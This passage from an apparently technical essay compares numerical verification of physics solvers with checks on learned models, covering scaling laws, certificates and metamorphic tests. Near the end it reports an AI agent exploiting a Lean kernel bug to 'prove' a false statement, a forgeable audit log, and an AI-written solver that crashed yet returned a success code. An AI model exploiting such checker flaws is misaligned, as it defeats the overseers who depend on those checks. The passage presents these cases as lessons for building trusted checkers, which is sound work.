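In this bound, the spacing of the training data plays the role of h, and the fineness of the new grid has no effect. Refining the mesh therefore means obtaining finer data and training again. This shrinks only the second term, because the first depends on how well the network learned the training values. An engineer would also need a value of c for both the network and the real system. Theory guarantees Hölder continuity for Darcy flow under standard conditions, which may explain why the Darcy loss hardly changed in the tests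 by Sakarvadia and colleagues, but it does not guarantee it for a flow with shocks.

### Training at several resolutions

As a remedy, Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend training on several resolutions at once. Networks trained on two resolutions improved at those two but not consistently at two others. Networks trained on all four did well on all four, even when most examples were coarse and only a few were fine. Coarse examples take little compute to generate, so this approach adds little to the total compute.

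This is useful to someone who needs a model at a few known resolutions, but it does not show what would happen at a resolution finer than any in the training set, and extrapolating to zero spacing requires knowing that.

A learned model can also fail when it is moved to a new resolution. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a network meant to replace an expensive part of a physics simulation. On held-out data from its training run, the network scored between 0.87 and 0.94 for changes in energy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On a full-resolution run it had never seen, the score fell to between 0.06 and 0.32. In a test on denser conditions, training on two resolutions together lowered the score from −0.08 to −0.92. That test changed the physical conditions as well as the resolution, so it can't isolate the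 effect of resolution. But it does show that adding a second resolution does not make up for missing data from the conditions in which the network will be used.

### Time step

Many learned simulators have no adjustable time step. A weather emulator that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead can run repeatedly to reach 12 or 18 hours, but it cannot predict the state after three. Other models learn a rate of change, dx/dt = N(x), where N is a neural network, and a standard numerical method moves the state forward. The simplest such method is Euler's, x(t + h) = x(t) + h N(x(t)). An analyst can run such a model with any step h, including one much shorter than the interval Δt between the training observations.

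Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, turned this into a convergence test. They trained a model on data spaced Δt apart, ran it with many step sizes h and plotted the error. On a simple oscillator with Δt = 0.1, a network trained with Euler's method was accurate at h = 0.1 and much worse at every other step size, including smaller ones. With a network trained using a fourth-order method, RK4, the error fell as h shrank and then levelled off at a small value. The same thing happened with two kinds of pendulum, a predator-prey model and a fluid flow.

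The oscillator is simple enough to work out by hand why Euler's method fails. Its true equations are x' = y and y' = −x, and its amplitude never changes. Applied to these equations, Euler's method makes the amplitude grow by about 0.5% in every step of 0.1. Training has to compensate for that growth to match the data, and the equations that do so perfectly are

x' = −0.05x + 0.998y, y' = −0.998x − 0.05y.

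The −0.05 terms are friction that the real oscillator does not have. At h = 0.1 the false friction exactly cancels the false growth, so the model passes any test on data with the same spacing. With very short steps, the growth disappears but the friction remains, so the oscillation loses 27% of its amplitude in every cycle. An engineer who calibrates a conventional model on a coarse mesh has the same problem. With RK4, whose error is far smaller, the best-fitting equations differ from the true ones by less than one part in a million.

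For models that pass the test, we can again divide the error as engineers do. Let f be the exact solution of the *learned* equation. Then f_h − f is the error from taking finite steps, which an engineer can estimate by halving h and calculating a GCI. The curve levels off at f − y, the difference between the learned equation's solution and reality, which shorter steps don't reduce. Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that passing shows only that the network has learned some continuous dynamics, which may not be the true dynamics. They also left out chaotic systems and very stiff ones, in which some processes happen much faster than others.

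The way a model is trained affects whether it passes. In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) show that when a model is trained by running it forward and comparing the result with data, the numerical method restricts which equations it can learn. Their alternative does not run the model forward during training. It draws a straight line between each pair of neighbouring observations, picks random points along the line, and trains the network to return the line's slope there. With the same training budget, its errors were less than a tenth of those of the usual methods, and the trained models could run with other numerical methods and step sizes without losing accuracy. For the oscillator with observations 0.1 apart, the best linear fit by this method has no false friction and a frequency correct to within one part in a million.

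Farenga and Manzoni also prove a result modelled on the Lax theorem. If the error in the learned rate of change is bounded, the error in the trajectory is at most that bound multiplied by a stability constant. But the constant depends on how sharply the learned rate of change varies from one state to another, and for a chaotic system such bounds usually grow exponentially with time.

Most learned models come with no such guarantee. *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) warns that the usual rules for choosing a time step assume that shorter steps reduce the error, which may not be true of a neural network. It also sets a minimum step equal to the time resolution of the training data, on the grounds that the model cannot meaningfully resolve anything faster. That minimum seems too strict for the oscillator, which does nothing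 surprising between observations, but it is right for systems that do. For example, hourly readings of sea level capture the tide but not the waves, so a model trained on them cannot recover the waves by taking shorter steps.

This matters in practice for control, because a robot may take observations at a different rate from the one used in training. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) trains a single model to handle different observation rates without retraining for each one. This is the equivalent in time of training at several resolutions, and it probably has the same limitation at rates outside the training range.

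### Model size and data

The closest resemblance to Richardson's formula is in the scaling laws of machine learning. Developers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fit the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and D the amount of training data. The loss falls towards a limit E as both grow, just as f(h) = f₀ + C h^p approaches f₀ as h shrinks. The two formulas mean quite different things, however.

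| | Mesh refinement | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst refines | Spacing h | Model size N and data D |
| Quantity in the formula | The result itself, such as drag | Average error over a test set |
| Exponents | Derived from the scheme, then checked | Fitted to earlier training runs |
| Each calculation | Can iterate until the equations balance | Training may stop short of the best fit |
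| Limit | Exact solution of the stated equations | Lowest average error possible on this kind of data |

The second row is important for safety. Richardson extrapolation estimates the error in a particular drag value, but a scaling law predicts only the average loss. Suppose pedestrians appear in one frame in 10,000 of a driving dataset. A larger model that halves the error in all the frames without pedestrians will nearly halve the average loss, even if its predictions about pedestrians do not improve.

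The limit E also depends on the data. It includes whatever is unpredictable in them, and it can be low even when the data are wrong or incomplete. A model trained on quiet Sunday traffic could come very close to E and still be useless for predicting rush hour.

The well-known Chinchilla scaling law shows how unreliable the limit can be. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and amount of training data, and used the results to build a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the same formula to them. The table compares the two fits, and its two rows of losses are calculated from each fit's unrounded coefficients.

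| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

A token is a word or part of a word. For a medium-sized model, the two fits agree to the second decimal place but their limits differ by 0.12, so curves that are indistinguishable in the middle of the data can still have different limits.

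The original fit went wrong mainly because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made them small enough to meet the program's stopping criterion. Incomplete iteration of this kind can also distort a mesh study. Early stopping also produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changed the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

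The practical advice survived. Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best balance by two other methods, which gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and they trained Chinchilla at that ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made little difference to the main results. The limit E and the exponent α were less robust to adding or subtracting a constant from every model's parameter count, as might happen if one team counts the parameters that represent individual words and another does not. This moved α from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. Engineers rarely face this kind of ambiguity when defining h on a uniform mesh.

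### Scaling laws for weather models

Weather emulators test the analogy better because they are world models of a physical system. Most learn from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a conventional numerical model. The limit of their scaling law is therefore the best achievable agreement with ERA5, which has its own errors.

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five model designs under the same conditions and fitted a power law to each. The data exponents ranged from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora, so ten times as much data would cut the loss by a factor of 2.2 for SFNO and 3.2 for Aurora. The exponents also varied between weather variables, and nobody could have derived them in advance. For one model, the benefit of extra parameters also depended on how much training data it had.

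Their formula has no E, so taken literally it predicts that enough data would reduce the error to zero. That is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can observe it completely. The formula may still fit well over the range they tested, but it can't be used to predict where the improvement will stop.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, checked how far such a curve can be trusted. They trained networks with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, over a thousandfold range of training budgets, and found a clear trend. They used it to choose the sizes and predict the losses of two larger models, trained with 5 and 37.5 times the largest budget in the fit. Both models' losses levelled off above the predicted values.

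The most likely reason is that they ran out of data. There is only one record of the Earth's weather, and the larger model went through it about 14 times. Its error on the training data kept falling, but its error on new data did not fall as much. Adjustments meant to discourage memorisation narrowed that gap but did not bring the loss back to the predicted level. With enough computing power, an engineer can always make a mesh finer, but more computing can't add observations to the weather record since 1979.

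Training the two larger models served the same purpose as adding a fourth mesh, since it could have shown that the fitted curve was wrong. A developer who cites a scaling law in a safety case should likewise predict the result of a larger run and then carry out that run. If the prediction holds, this is decent evidence about average error up to that size, but little evidence about error in larger models.

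Even a successful prediction would cover only one six-hour step. Subramanian and colleagues found that forecasts up to ten days ahead also improved with more computing, but the improvement began to level off at the largest computing budgets. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) reuses their network design and data to study how error grows over repeated steps and how scaling differs between weather variables and forecast lengths. Its results would be more relevant to a safety case, which usually depends on one quantity at one time horizon.

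### What to report when there is no convergence rate

Jakeman and colleagues explain why the usual tests are hard to apply to learned models. Most neural networks have no theoretical convergence rate to compare with the observed one. They also have no standard refinement procedure, since nobody knows exactly how width and depth should grow with the data. And the error often stops falling because training has settled on a good but suboptimal solution. These problems can hide the small differences between results that Richardson's method depends on.

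The common practice is to train a network once and report its score on held-out data. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient, because one score does not show how much the error would change with different data or a different model. They recommend several tests in its place:

- Train the model on different samples of the data and report how much the error varies.
- Repeat the training with different random seeds and starting values.
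- Where it is affordable, vary the size of the model and the amount of data. Otherwise, concentrate on the configuration that will actually be deployed.
- Generate artificial data from a model whose parameters are known, train a new model on them, and check whether it recovers the original's parameters or predictions.

The test with artificial data is the closest equivalent to a manufactured solution. Jakeman and colleagues suggest generating the data with a randomly chosen model of the same type, which guarantees that a perfect answer exists. If training fails to find it, something is wrong with the program, the training method or the amount of data. For neural networks, comparing predictions is usually better than comparing parameters, because swapping two units inside a network changes the list of parameters without changing what the network does. Like a manufactured solution, the test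 cannot reveal that the real data are unsuitable.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the error comes from chance. Suppose five versions of a driving model trained this way predict stopping distances between 41 and 43 metres. If the car really needs 50, all five predictions are at least 7 metres too short, despite the small spread. The versions share their data and design, so they can share a bias, as the flow codes at the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop did. A large spread is more informative, because at least some of the versions must then be wrong.

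Jakeman and colleagues still want developers to run convergence tests where no theory exists, and to publish the results. If the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples, as it does when averaging random samples, there is some reason to expect more data to help. If the error has stopped falling, the developer may need a better model. The error curve is useful for diagnosis, but it has no theoretical rate to match, so it is less reliable than an order test for finding programming mistakes.

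### Learned models with a convergence theory

Some learned models do have a convergence theory. Jakeman and colleagues name polynomial chaos expansions, Gaussian processes and certain operator-learning methods.

A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the uncertain inputs, and an analyst refines it by raising the degree. For very smooth functions, the error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/degree. For example, the best polynomial approximations to e^x between −1 and 1 have a maximum error of about 0.045 at degree 2, 0.0005 at degree 4 and 0.000003 at degree 6. Incomplete training is not a concern when the coefficients are fitted by least squares, because the problem is linear and a computer can solve it almost exactly.

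A Gaussian process treats the unknown outputs as random variables with a joint normal distribution, where nearby inputs have similar outputs. Giacomini and Díez (2026) explain in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* that with noise-free data the method passes exactly through every known value. The equivalent of the grid spacing h is the fill distance, the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest data point. If the true function is as smooth as the model assumes, the error shrinks at least as fast as a known power of the fill distance. If it is less smooth, the error shrinks more slowly, much as a shock or a sharp corner lowers a flow code's order of accuracy.

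Both methods work best with few inputs. A grid with 10 values for each input needs 1,000 simulations for three inputs and a million for six. Giacomini and Díez describe sparse grids, which leave out most of these points, but the number of points still grows quickly as inputs are added. Gaussian processes also need much more computation as the dataset grows. An engineer could reasonably use either method to build a surrogate that predicts a car's stopping distance from speed, road friction and slope, then add simulations until the error fell at the expected rate. Neither method could predict a pedestrian's next move from a camera image. For an image with a million pixels, a grid with even two values per pixel would be too large to sample, and there is no reason to expect the pedestrian's next move to be a smooth function of the pixel values.

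## Checking each answer instead of the program that produced it

Most learned models have neither a mesh to refine nor a theory that predicts how fast their errors should shrink. For some problems, though, anyone can check an answer without inspecting whatever produced it. If a program gives 1.41421 as the square root of 2, squaring is enough to check it. Since 1.41421² is just under 2 and 1.41422² is just over, the root lies between 1.41421 and 1.41422.

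Mathematicians call an error bound *a posteriori* when they calculate it from a finished answer. Such bounds exist for many of the equations that engineers solve, and they hold whether the answer came from a good solver, a faulty one or a neural network. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) applied one checking program to a standard simulation package, programs with planted bugs, solvers written by language models, and neural networks.

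### Bracketing the answer

A network of five resistors shows how the method works. Current enters at one terminal, leaves at another and can take two routes. The upper route has a 1-ohm resistor followed by a 2-ohm one, and the lower route has them in the opposite order. A fifth resistor, of 1 ohm, joins the midpoints of the two routes. The resistance R of the network is 1.4 ohms, but we can find upper and lower bounds on it without solving the circuit.

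With 1 volt across the terminals, we can guess that the midpoints are at 0.6 and 0.4 volts. Adding up (voltage difference)² / resistance over the five resistors gives a power of 0.72 watts. By Dirichlet's principle, no guess that is right at the terminals gives a lower power than the true voltages. The true power, 1/R, is therefore at most 0.72, so R is at least 1.389 ohms.

An upper limit on R comes from guessing the currents. One guess, for 1 ampere in total, is 0.65 into the upper route, 0.35 into the lower one and 0.30 across the middle. The guess only has to make the current leaving each midpoint equal the current entering it. Adding up current² × resistance gives 1.425 watts. By Thomson's principle, no guess that obeys this rule can give less power than the true currents do. At 1 ampere the true power numerically equals R, so R is at most 1.425 ohms. A worse guess would widen the bracket,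 but R would still lie inside it.

The same approach works for a solid conductor. Let σ be its conductivity and u the true voltage at each point, or potential. In a steady state no charge builds up, so ∇·(σ∇u) = 0. A potential v is admissible if it is continuous and has the right values on the electrodes. A current F is admissible if it conserves charge exactly and does not cross the insulating walls. In 1947 William Prager and John Synge proved that

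‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the integral of |X|²/σ, which is a power. The terms on the left are the squared errors in v and F, which nobody can calculate without knowing u. The right-hand side, usually written η², contains only the two guesses.

This is Pythagoras' theorem, because the two errors are perpendicular. Integration by parts shows that they are, since v − u is zero on the electrodes and σ∇u − F conserves charge and does not cross the walls.

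If the two guesses nearly agree, both must be nearly right, because each satisfies a different half of the problem exactly. Two ordinary simulations, by contrast, can agree because they share a bias.

Exact charge conservation matters. Another bound allows the current to lose a little charge, but adds a term for the loss. When Dovelos tried this bound on an accurate solution, using a current from simple averaging, the extra term was 3,100, although the true field measured only 0.10 on the same scale. Almost all of the loss occurred in two cells 1 nanometre wide.

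### A checker that never runs a solver

Dovelos built the checker for an earlier paper, *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*. The paper concerns a treatment in which doctors kill selected heart muscle with a strong electric field. In the model, a metal electrode touches the muscle, with blood around it, and one quantity of interest is the impedance between the electrode and the ground.

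A solver returns its answer with a certificate, here an admissible potential and an admissible current. It stores the current as the curl of another function, so the current automatically conserves charge, even after rounding. The checker then works in four steps.

1. It compares the mesh with the geometry in a written specification.
2. It checks that the potential has exactly the specified values on the electrode and the ground, and that no current crosses an insulating wall.
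3. It rebuilds both fields from the stored numbers and integrates them, keeping a strict bound on its own rounding errors.
4. It returns an interval that must contain the impedance defined by the specification.

The specification is about 220 lines of Python long and the checker about 790, and both rely on two numerical libraries. For a good solution, the interval runs from 93.950274 to 93.950276 ohms. A faster version of the checker takes about a tenth as long as the solver.

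The checker rejects any output that fails one of the first two steps. For the rest, Dovelos compares the interval with the impedance the solver reported. Dovelos calls that value refuted if it lies outside the interval, certified if the interval is narrow enough to prove it to within a chosen tolerance (0.1% in most of the tests), and unsupported if the interval contains it but is too wide.

Certificates can also cover uncertain inputs. The definition of an admissible field does not involve conductivity, so a mixture of two certificates is still admissible at every conductivity in between. Dovelos mixed 17 certificates to prove that, in the model, a 1,000-volt treatment kills muscle to a depth of 3.50 to 3.75 mm for any ratio of blood to muscle conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75. This assumes a lethal threshold of 700 volts per centimetre. If the threshold could be anywhere from 600 to 800, the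 depth range widens to 3.25–4.25 mm, and only experiments can narrow it.

Bounds on local quantities are weaker. The uncertainty in the impedance is proportional to η², where η measures the error in the whole model, but the uncertainty in the field at one spot is proportional to η. On one well-designed set of meshes, the certificate placed the field beside the electrode's edge between 5,655 and 5,684 volts per centimetre. The GCI band was about 0.001 wide and agreed with the best available value. When a mesh study converges well, it can be far more precise than the certificate, but its result is still an estimate.

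### Bugs that pass a mesh study

The bounds for FEniCSx, a widely used finite-element package, were the same as those for Dovelos's own solver on the same mesh. Dovelos also ran FEniCSx on meshes like those a typical user would make. The impedance converged steadily, at an observed order of 1.09. With a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI band ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms and just missed the true value of 93.9503. With a factor of 3, the band contained the true value. Roache would have used 3 here because the observed order was far from the formal one, but that gap was the only warning for an engineer who chose 1.25. The certified interval contained the true value on every mesh.

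Dovelos then made five faulty versions of a correct program, each with a plausible one-line bug. On three successively finer meshes, the changes in impedance shrank steadily in every version, so all five would have passed a mesh study.

| Bug | Impedance, ohms (true value 93.95) | Verdict | Certified interval, ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected | – |
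| Voltage set only on the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Rejected | – |
| Muscle and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Refuted | 88.62–93.98 |
| Weight for rotational symmetry missing | 0.393 | Refuted | 40.34–93.98 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted | 93.90–93.98 |

The insulated boundary is the most worrying bug because it makes the impedance only 0.2% too high, so the result looks right. The checker rejected the output because the specification required the potential on the top boundary to be zero, and it was not.

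These programs returned only a potential, so a separate program, the adapter, supplied the current by fitting an admissible current to the potential, using the specified conductivities. This amounts to solving the problem a second time and takes about as long as the first solution. The upper limit of 93.98 ohms came from the adapter, and it ruled out the answers computed with swapped conductivities and with the 2π missing. The test's ability to catch errors therefore depends partly on a second, correct solution.

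Nobody has to trust the adapter, because a bad current can only raise the upper limit. In the earlier paper, a solver with swapped conductivities supplied its own current. The resulting interval ran from 88.6 to 220.9 ohms, which neither supported nor refuted the solver's answer.

Dovelos also asked language models to write solvers from the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct 88-line program, which Dovelos later modified to make the five faulty versions. The program's output was 93.8997 ohms, which the checker certified to 0.1%.

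A smaller open model, Qwen 3.8, wrote two programs. One crashed without producing valid numbers but still returned the exit code for success. The other set the electrode's voltage but never included it in the equations, so the potential dropped to zero within one cell. The impedance it computed converged towards about 0.00006 ohms, too low by a factor of 1.5 million. The certified interval ran from 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms, which was too wide to support the answer.

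Any engineer would notice an error that large, so the insulated boundary is better evidence for the method. Three programs are also too few to estimate how often language models make such mistakes. Dovelos cites a larger benchmark, in which 39–40% of the simulation input files that language models generated ran without error but described the wrong equations.

### Surrogates and conformal intervals

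Neural network predictions can have certificates too. Dovelos extracted a few typical patterns from a set of solved cases and trained a small network to predict how much of each pattern to use. Any such combination is admissible once the boundary values are set, so every prediction comes with its own certificate. One surrogate took the conductivity ratio as its input, and another also took the electrode's length.

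| Surrogate and test cases | Tests | Certified intervals containing the true value | Width of certified interval | 90% conformal intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside training range | 6 | 6 | up to 0.002% | 5 |
| One input, outside | 6 | 6 | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs, inside training range | 12 | 12 | up to 0.002% | 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 8 | 8 | 0.3–25% | 0 |

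The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. These predictions were off by 0.02–0.9% inside the training range and by 19–140% outside it, and the checker refuted them in every test. The impedance calculated from the same network's fields was much more accurate.

The last column shows conformal prediction, a common way to put error bars on a learned model's output. The developer sets aside some cases, measures the model's error on each and ranks the errors by size. With 20 cases and a 90% target, the standard rule takes the 19th smallest error as the half-width of every interval. If a new case comes from the same source as those 20, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. So the chance that the new error is no larger than the half-width is at least 19/21, or about 90%. The argument requires no assumptions about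 how the model works.

However, the 90% is an average over all the cases the source might produce. Suppose nine tenths of a driving dataset comes from daytime and one tenth from night. Intervals that are always right by day and always wrong at night have 90% coverage but are useless to anyone driving at night. Statisticians have proved that, in general, no method can guarantee the coverage for each individual input without further assumptions.

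The conformal guarantee also doesn't apply when new cases come from a different source. Outside the training range, the surrogates' errors were at least nine times the conformal half-width, so none of the 14 intervals contained the true value. The user got no warning of this from the conformal intervals, but could see a warning in the certified intervals, which became much wider.

### Small errors with useless bounds

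A certificate can also be valid but too loose to be useful. Dovelos trained a Fourier neural operator to predict the potential and current at every mesh point. On one test inside its training range, with 1 volt on the electrode, half of its errors in the potential were below 0.36 millivolts and none exceeded 9 millivolts. Yet the certified intervals for the impedance were more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance.

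The certificate measures error in energy, which depends on how steeply the potential changes from point to point. To resolve the abrupt changes at the electrode's corners, the mesh has cells only 1 nanometre thick. If the network's errors on the two sides of such a cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, the field inside the cell is wrong by

0.0001 V / 0.000000001 m = 100,000 volts per metre.

The true field in the muscle beside the electrode's edge is about 570 volts per metre, and the energy depends on the square of the field. The wide bounds were warranted, because the impedance calculated from the network's potential was 98–99% too low. A developer who reported only the average error at the mesh points would have missed this error.

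Dovelos then mapped the same network's output onto a triangular mesh with tiny cells only at the corners. Without retraining, the intervals inside the training range narrowed to 2.8–5.1% of the impedance. Training the network to reduce the energy error and doubling the number of waves it used in each direction narrowed them to 0.57–0.84%. Quadrupling the training data made almost no difference. Outside the training range, the intervals still ranged from 9% of the impedance to 42 times the impedance.

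The network saved little time. Predicting and checking took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 for solving the problem in FEniCSx and checking that. The FEniCSx interval was also at least 200,000 times narrower. Certified surrogates would be more useful for large problems, where solving takes much longer than checking, but Dovelos has not tested any.

### How far such bounds extend

All these results concern one linear, steady problem with rotational symmetry. The symmetry only simplifies the calculation, and Dovelos describes how to extend the method to three dimensions and to tissue whose conductivity rises with the field. A two-sided bracket is possible in both cases because the solution still minimises an energy, but turbulent flow has no such minimum principle.

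For other equations, a posteriori bounds often have the same form as the stability inequality behind the Lax theorem, error ≤ K × residual, where the residual measures how far the answer is from satisfying the equations. In a chaotic system, K grows so fast with simulated time that a bound on a long rollout would be valid but too wide to use.

The guarantee also covers only the stated equations. If the specification contains the wrong units or geometry, the checker will certify answers to the wrong problem. Dovelos's checker, solver and adapter share the rules that locate boundary points, so a mistake in those rules would affect all three.

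### Periodic orbits in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, researchers can sometimes certify a feature of the motion even though they cannot certify a long forecast. Loh and Mireles James (2026) did this for periodic orbits, which are motions that repeat exactly, in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*. One example is the Mackey–Glass equation, a model from physiology in which the rate of change depends on an earlier state. They fitted polynomial models to simulated data from the equation, used one to construct an approximate periodic orbit, and tried to prove that the original equation has a true orbit nearby.

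The proof uses a variant of Newton's method, which repeatedly corrects an approximate solution. Let Y bound the size of the first correction, α the error in the method's linear approximation, and Z₂ how quickly that approximation worsens away from the starting point. A true orbit exists within distance r if

Y − (1 − α) r + Z₂ r² < 0 and α + 2 Z₂ r < 1.

Loh and Mireles James found Y = 0.00042, α = 0.07 and Z₂ = 247, and r = 0.0006 satisfies both conditions. A more precise calculation put the actual distance at about 0.00042, so the bound was fairly tight.

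The fitted model behind this orbit was poor in other ways. It left the plausible range after about 58 time units when run freely from a typical state. The certificate provides assurance only for this orbit, not for the model's other predictions. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the orbit may exist even if the bounds are too loose to prove it.

They also certified an orbit of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, to within 0.00001. To do this, they trained the surrogate on exact derivatives from a close approximation to the equation. An engineer with only measurements would not have those derivatives. When they trained the surrogate on simulated readings from fixed sensors instead, they could certify an orbit only after correcting it with the true equation.

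### Metamorphic tests

When testers can't calculate an error bound, they can still check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. For example, mirroring the input to a flow model should mirror the predicted flow. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts flow past a cylinder. Its median error one step ahead was about 2%, but on a perfectly symmetric mesh, its prediction for a mirrored input differed from the mirror image of its original prediction by 110%. That mesh contained no cylinder and was unlike the training data, so the figure may exaggerate the problem in normal use, but it does show that the network had not learned the symmetry.

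A relation is a fair test only where it holds. In the original data the cylinder is 7.2 mm off centre, so exact mirror symmetry does not apply. A test that assumes constant density would be wrong for air moving near the speed of sound. The tolerance must also be larger than the measurement error. On the coarse cylinder mesh, even the reference data appeared to create and destroy fluid, so Li and colleagues could not test directly whether the network conserved mass.

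They also planted ten faults in the pipeline around the network, and their tests detected five. None of the tests detected multiplying the whole output by a constant, even by four. The tests also missed setting the sideways velocity to zero everywhere, because zero is its own mirror image. Metamorphic tests can show that a model is wrong, but a model that passes them could still have a large error.

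### Barrier certificates for controllers

A controller's safety often depends on whether the system can ever reach a dangerous state. A barrier certificate can prove that it can't, without simulating any trajectories. The certificate is a function B of the system's state that is zero or positive at every starting state, negative at every dangerous one, and increasing over time wherever B = 0. To reach a dangerous state, the system would have to cross B = 0 from the positive side, which it can't do because B is always increasing there.

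*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose these functions. In one example, the state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the danger zone is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². B is at least 0.64 at the start and negative throughout the danger zone, because the zone's nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin. On the circle where B = 0, B increases over time at a rate of at least 0.3.

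An automatic solver checked the simpler conditions but ran out of time on the last one, which involves a cosine. A language model then wrote a proof for the proof assistant Lean, which accepted the model's third attempt.

Cao and colleagues' system proved certificates for 81 of 105 problems, including 40 of the 51 that earlier tools could handle. The earlier tools had solved 19 of those 51 by their own criteria, but only 11 of the solutions passed an exact check. Some tools had accepted approximate results or ignored a small region around the resting point of the system being analyzed. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a learned certificate function may not have the properties it needs, so the separate check is essential.

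The proof still depends on the equations of motion. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) fits those equations to recorded data and then proves that the controller is stable under them. To apply such a proof to the real machine, an engineer also needs a bound on how far the fitted equations are from the true ones.

### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

Finding a certificate can take a long search, but checking one is usually much easier, so the approach suits work by an AI that nobody fully trusts. As long as the checker is sound, the bound holds whether the AI was careful, careless or trying to deceive. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) makes this point about control proofs written by AI, and Ammann plans to use the same division of work at ARIA.

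A capable AI may also find mistakes in the checker. Lean checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model helped find a bug that made the kernel unsound, and that later AI testing found three more soundness problems. An OpenAI agent used one of these to produce two separate "proofs" of a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed all four.

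The software around the kernel can also fail. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* reports that AI agents reviewing the work found two defects in its checks. A rounding error could give a limit of 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic gives 10,001. More seriously, the audit relied on a log that a submitted file could forge, so it accepted a proof of a false statement.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which concerns AI proofs of open mathematical problems, describes a stricter arrangement. The examiners keep their own copy of the statement to be proved. A program called Comparator compiles the AI's submission in isolation and checks that the statement and every definition it depends on match that copy. It allows only approved axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The examiners then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolation software.

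Simulation needs a similar separation, so the AI that writes a solver should not be able to change the specification or the checker. Dovelos's checker rejects an output if even one boundary value is off by a billionth of a volt, but the checker's correctness depends on tests and on the short proofs behind the bounds. Dovelos suggests having a proof assistant check both the theorems and the program. People would then have to trust only the specification and the proof assistant's kernel.

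If the same AI writes the specification and the solver, a certificate shows only that the answer fits the AI's own description of the problem. Someone else has to write or audit the specification, as with manufactured solutions. A video predictor has no specification, so nobody can certify its predictions this way, though metamorphic tests can still expose some of its errors.

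## Testing learned and AI-written world models against the things they represent

Nobody can certify a model that has no specification, so the evidence for it has to come from validation against the robots, roads or storms it represents. Engineers would want to know whether the test data were independent of the model, how uncertain the measurements were, which conditions the tests covered, and whether any of those conditions were close to the ones that matter for the decision.

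### Robots in generated video

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested whether generated video could stand in for the robot's real surroundings. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict what four cameras would show as the robot moved through a given series of poses. The policy chooses movements based on the generated images, and Veo then generates the next images. Each run lasts eight seconds, and a person marks it as a success or a failure.

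The team compared eight versions of a policy on a real two-armed robot and in the simulator, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions with good accuracy, and its success rates rose in line with the real ones but were too low. If each version ran once per combination, a real success rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so even the real trials could not reliably distinguish versions with similar success rates.

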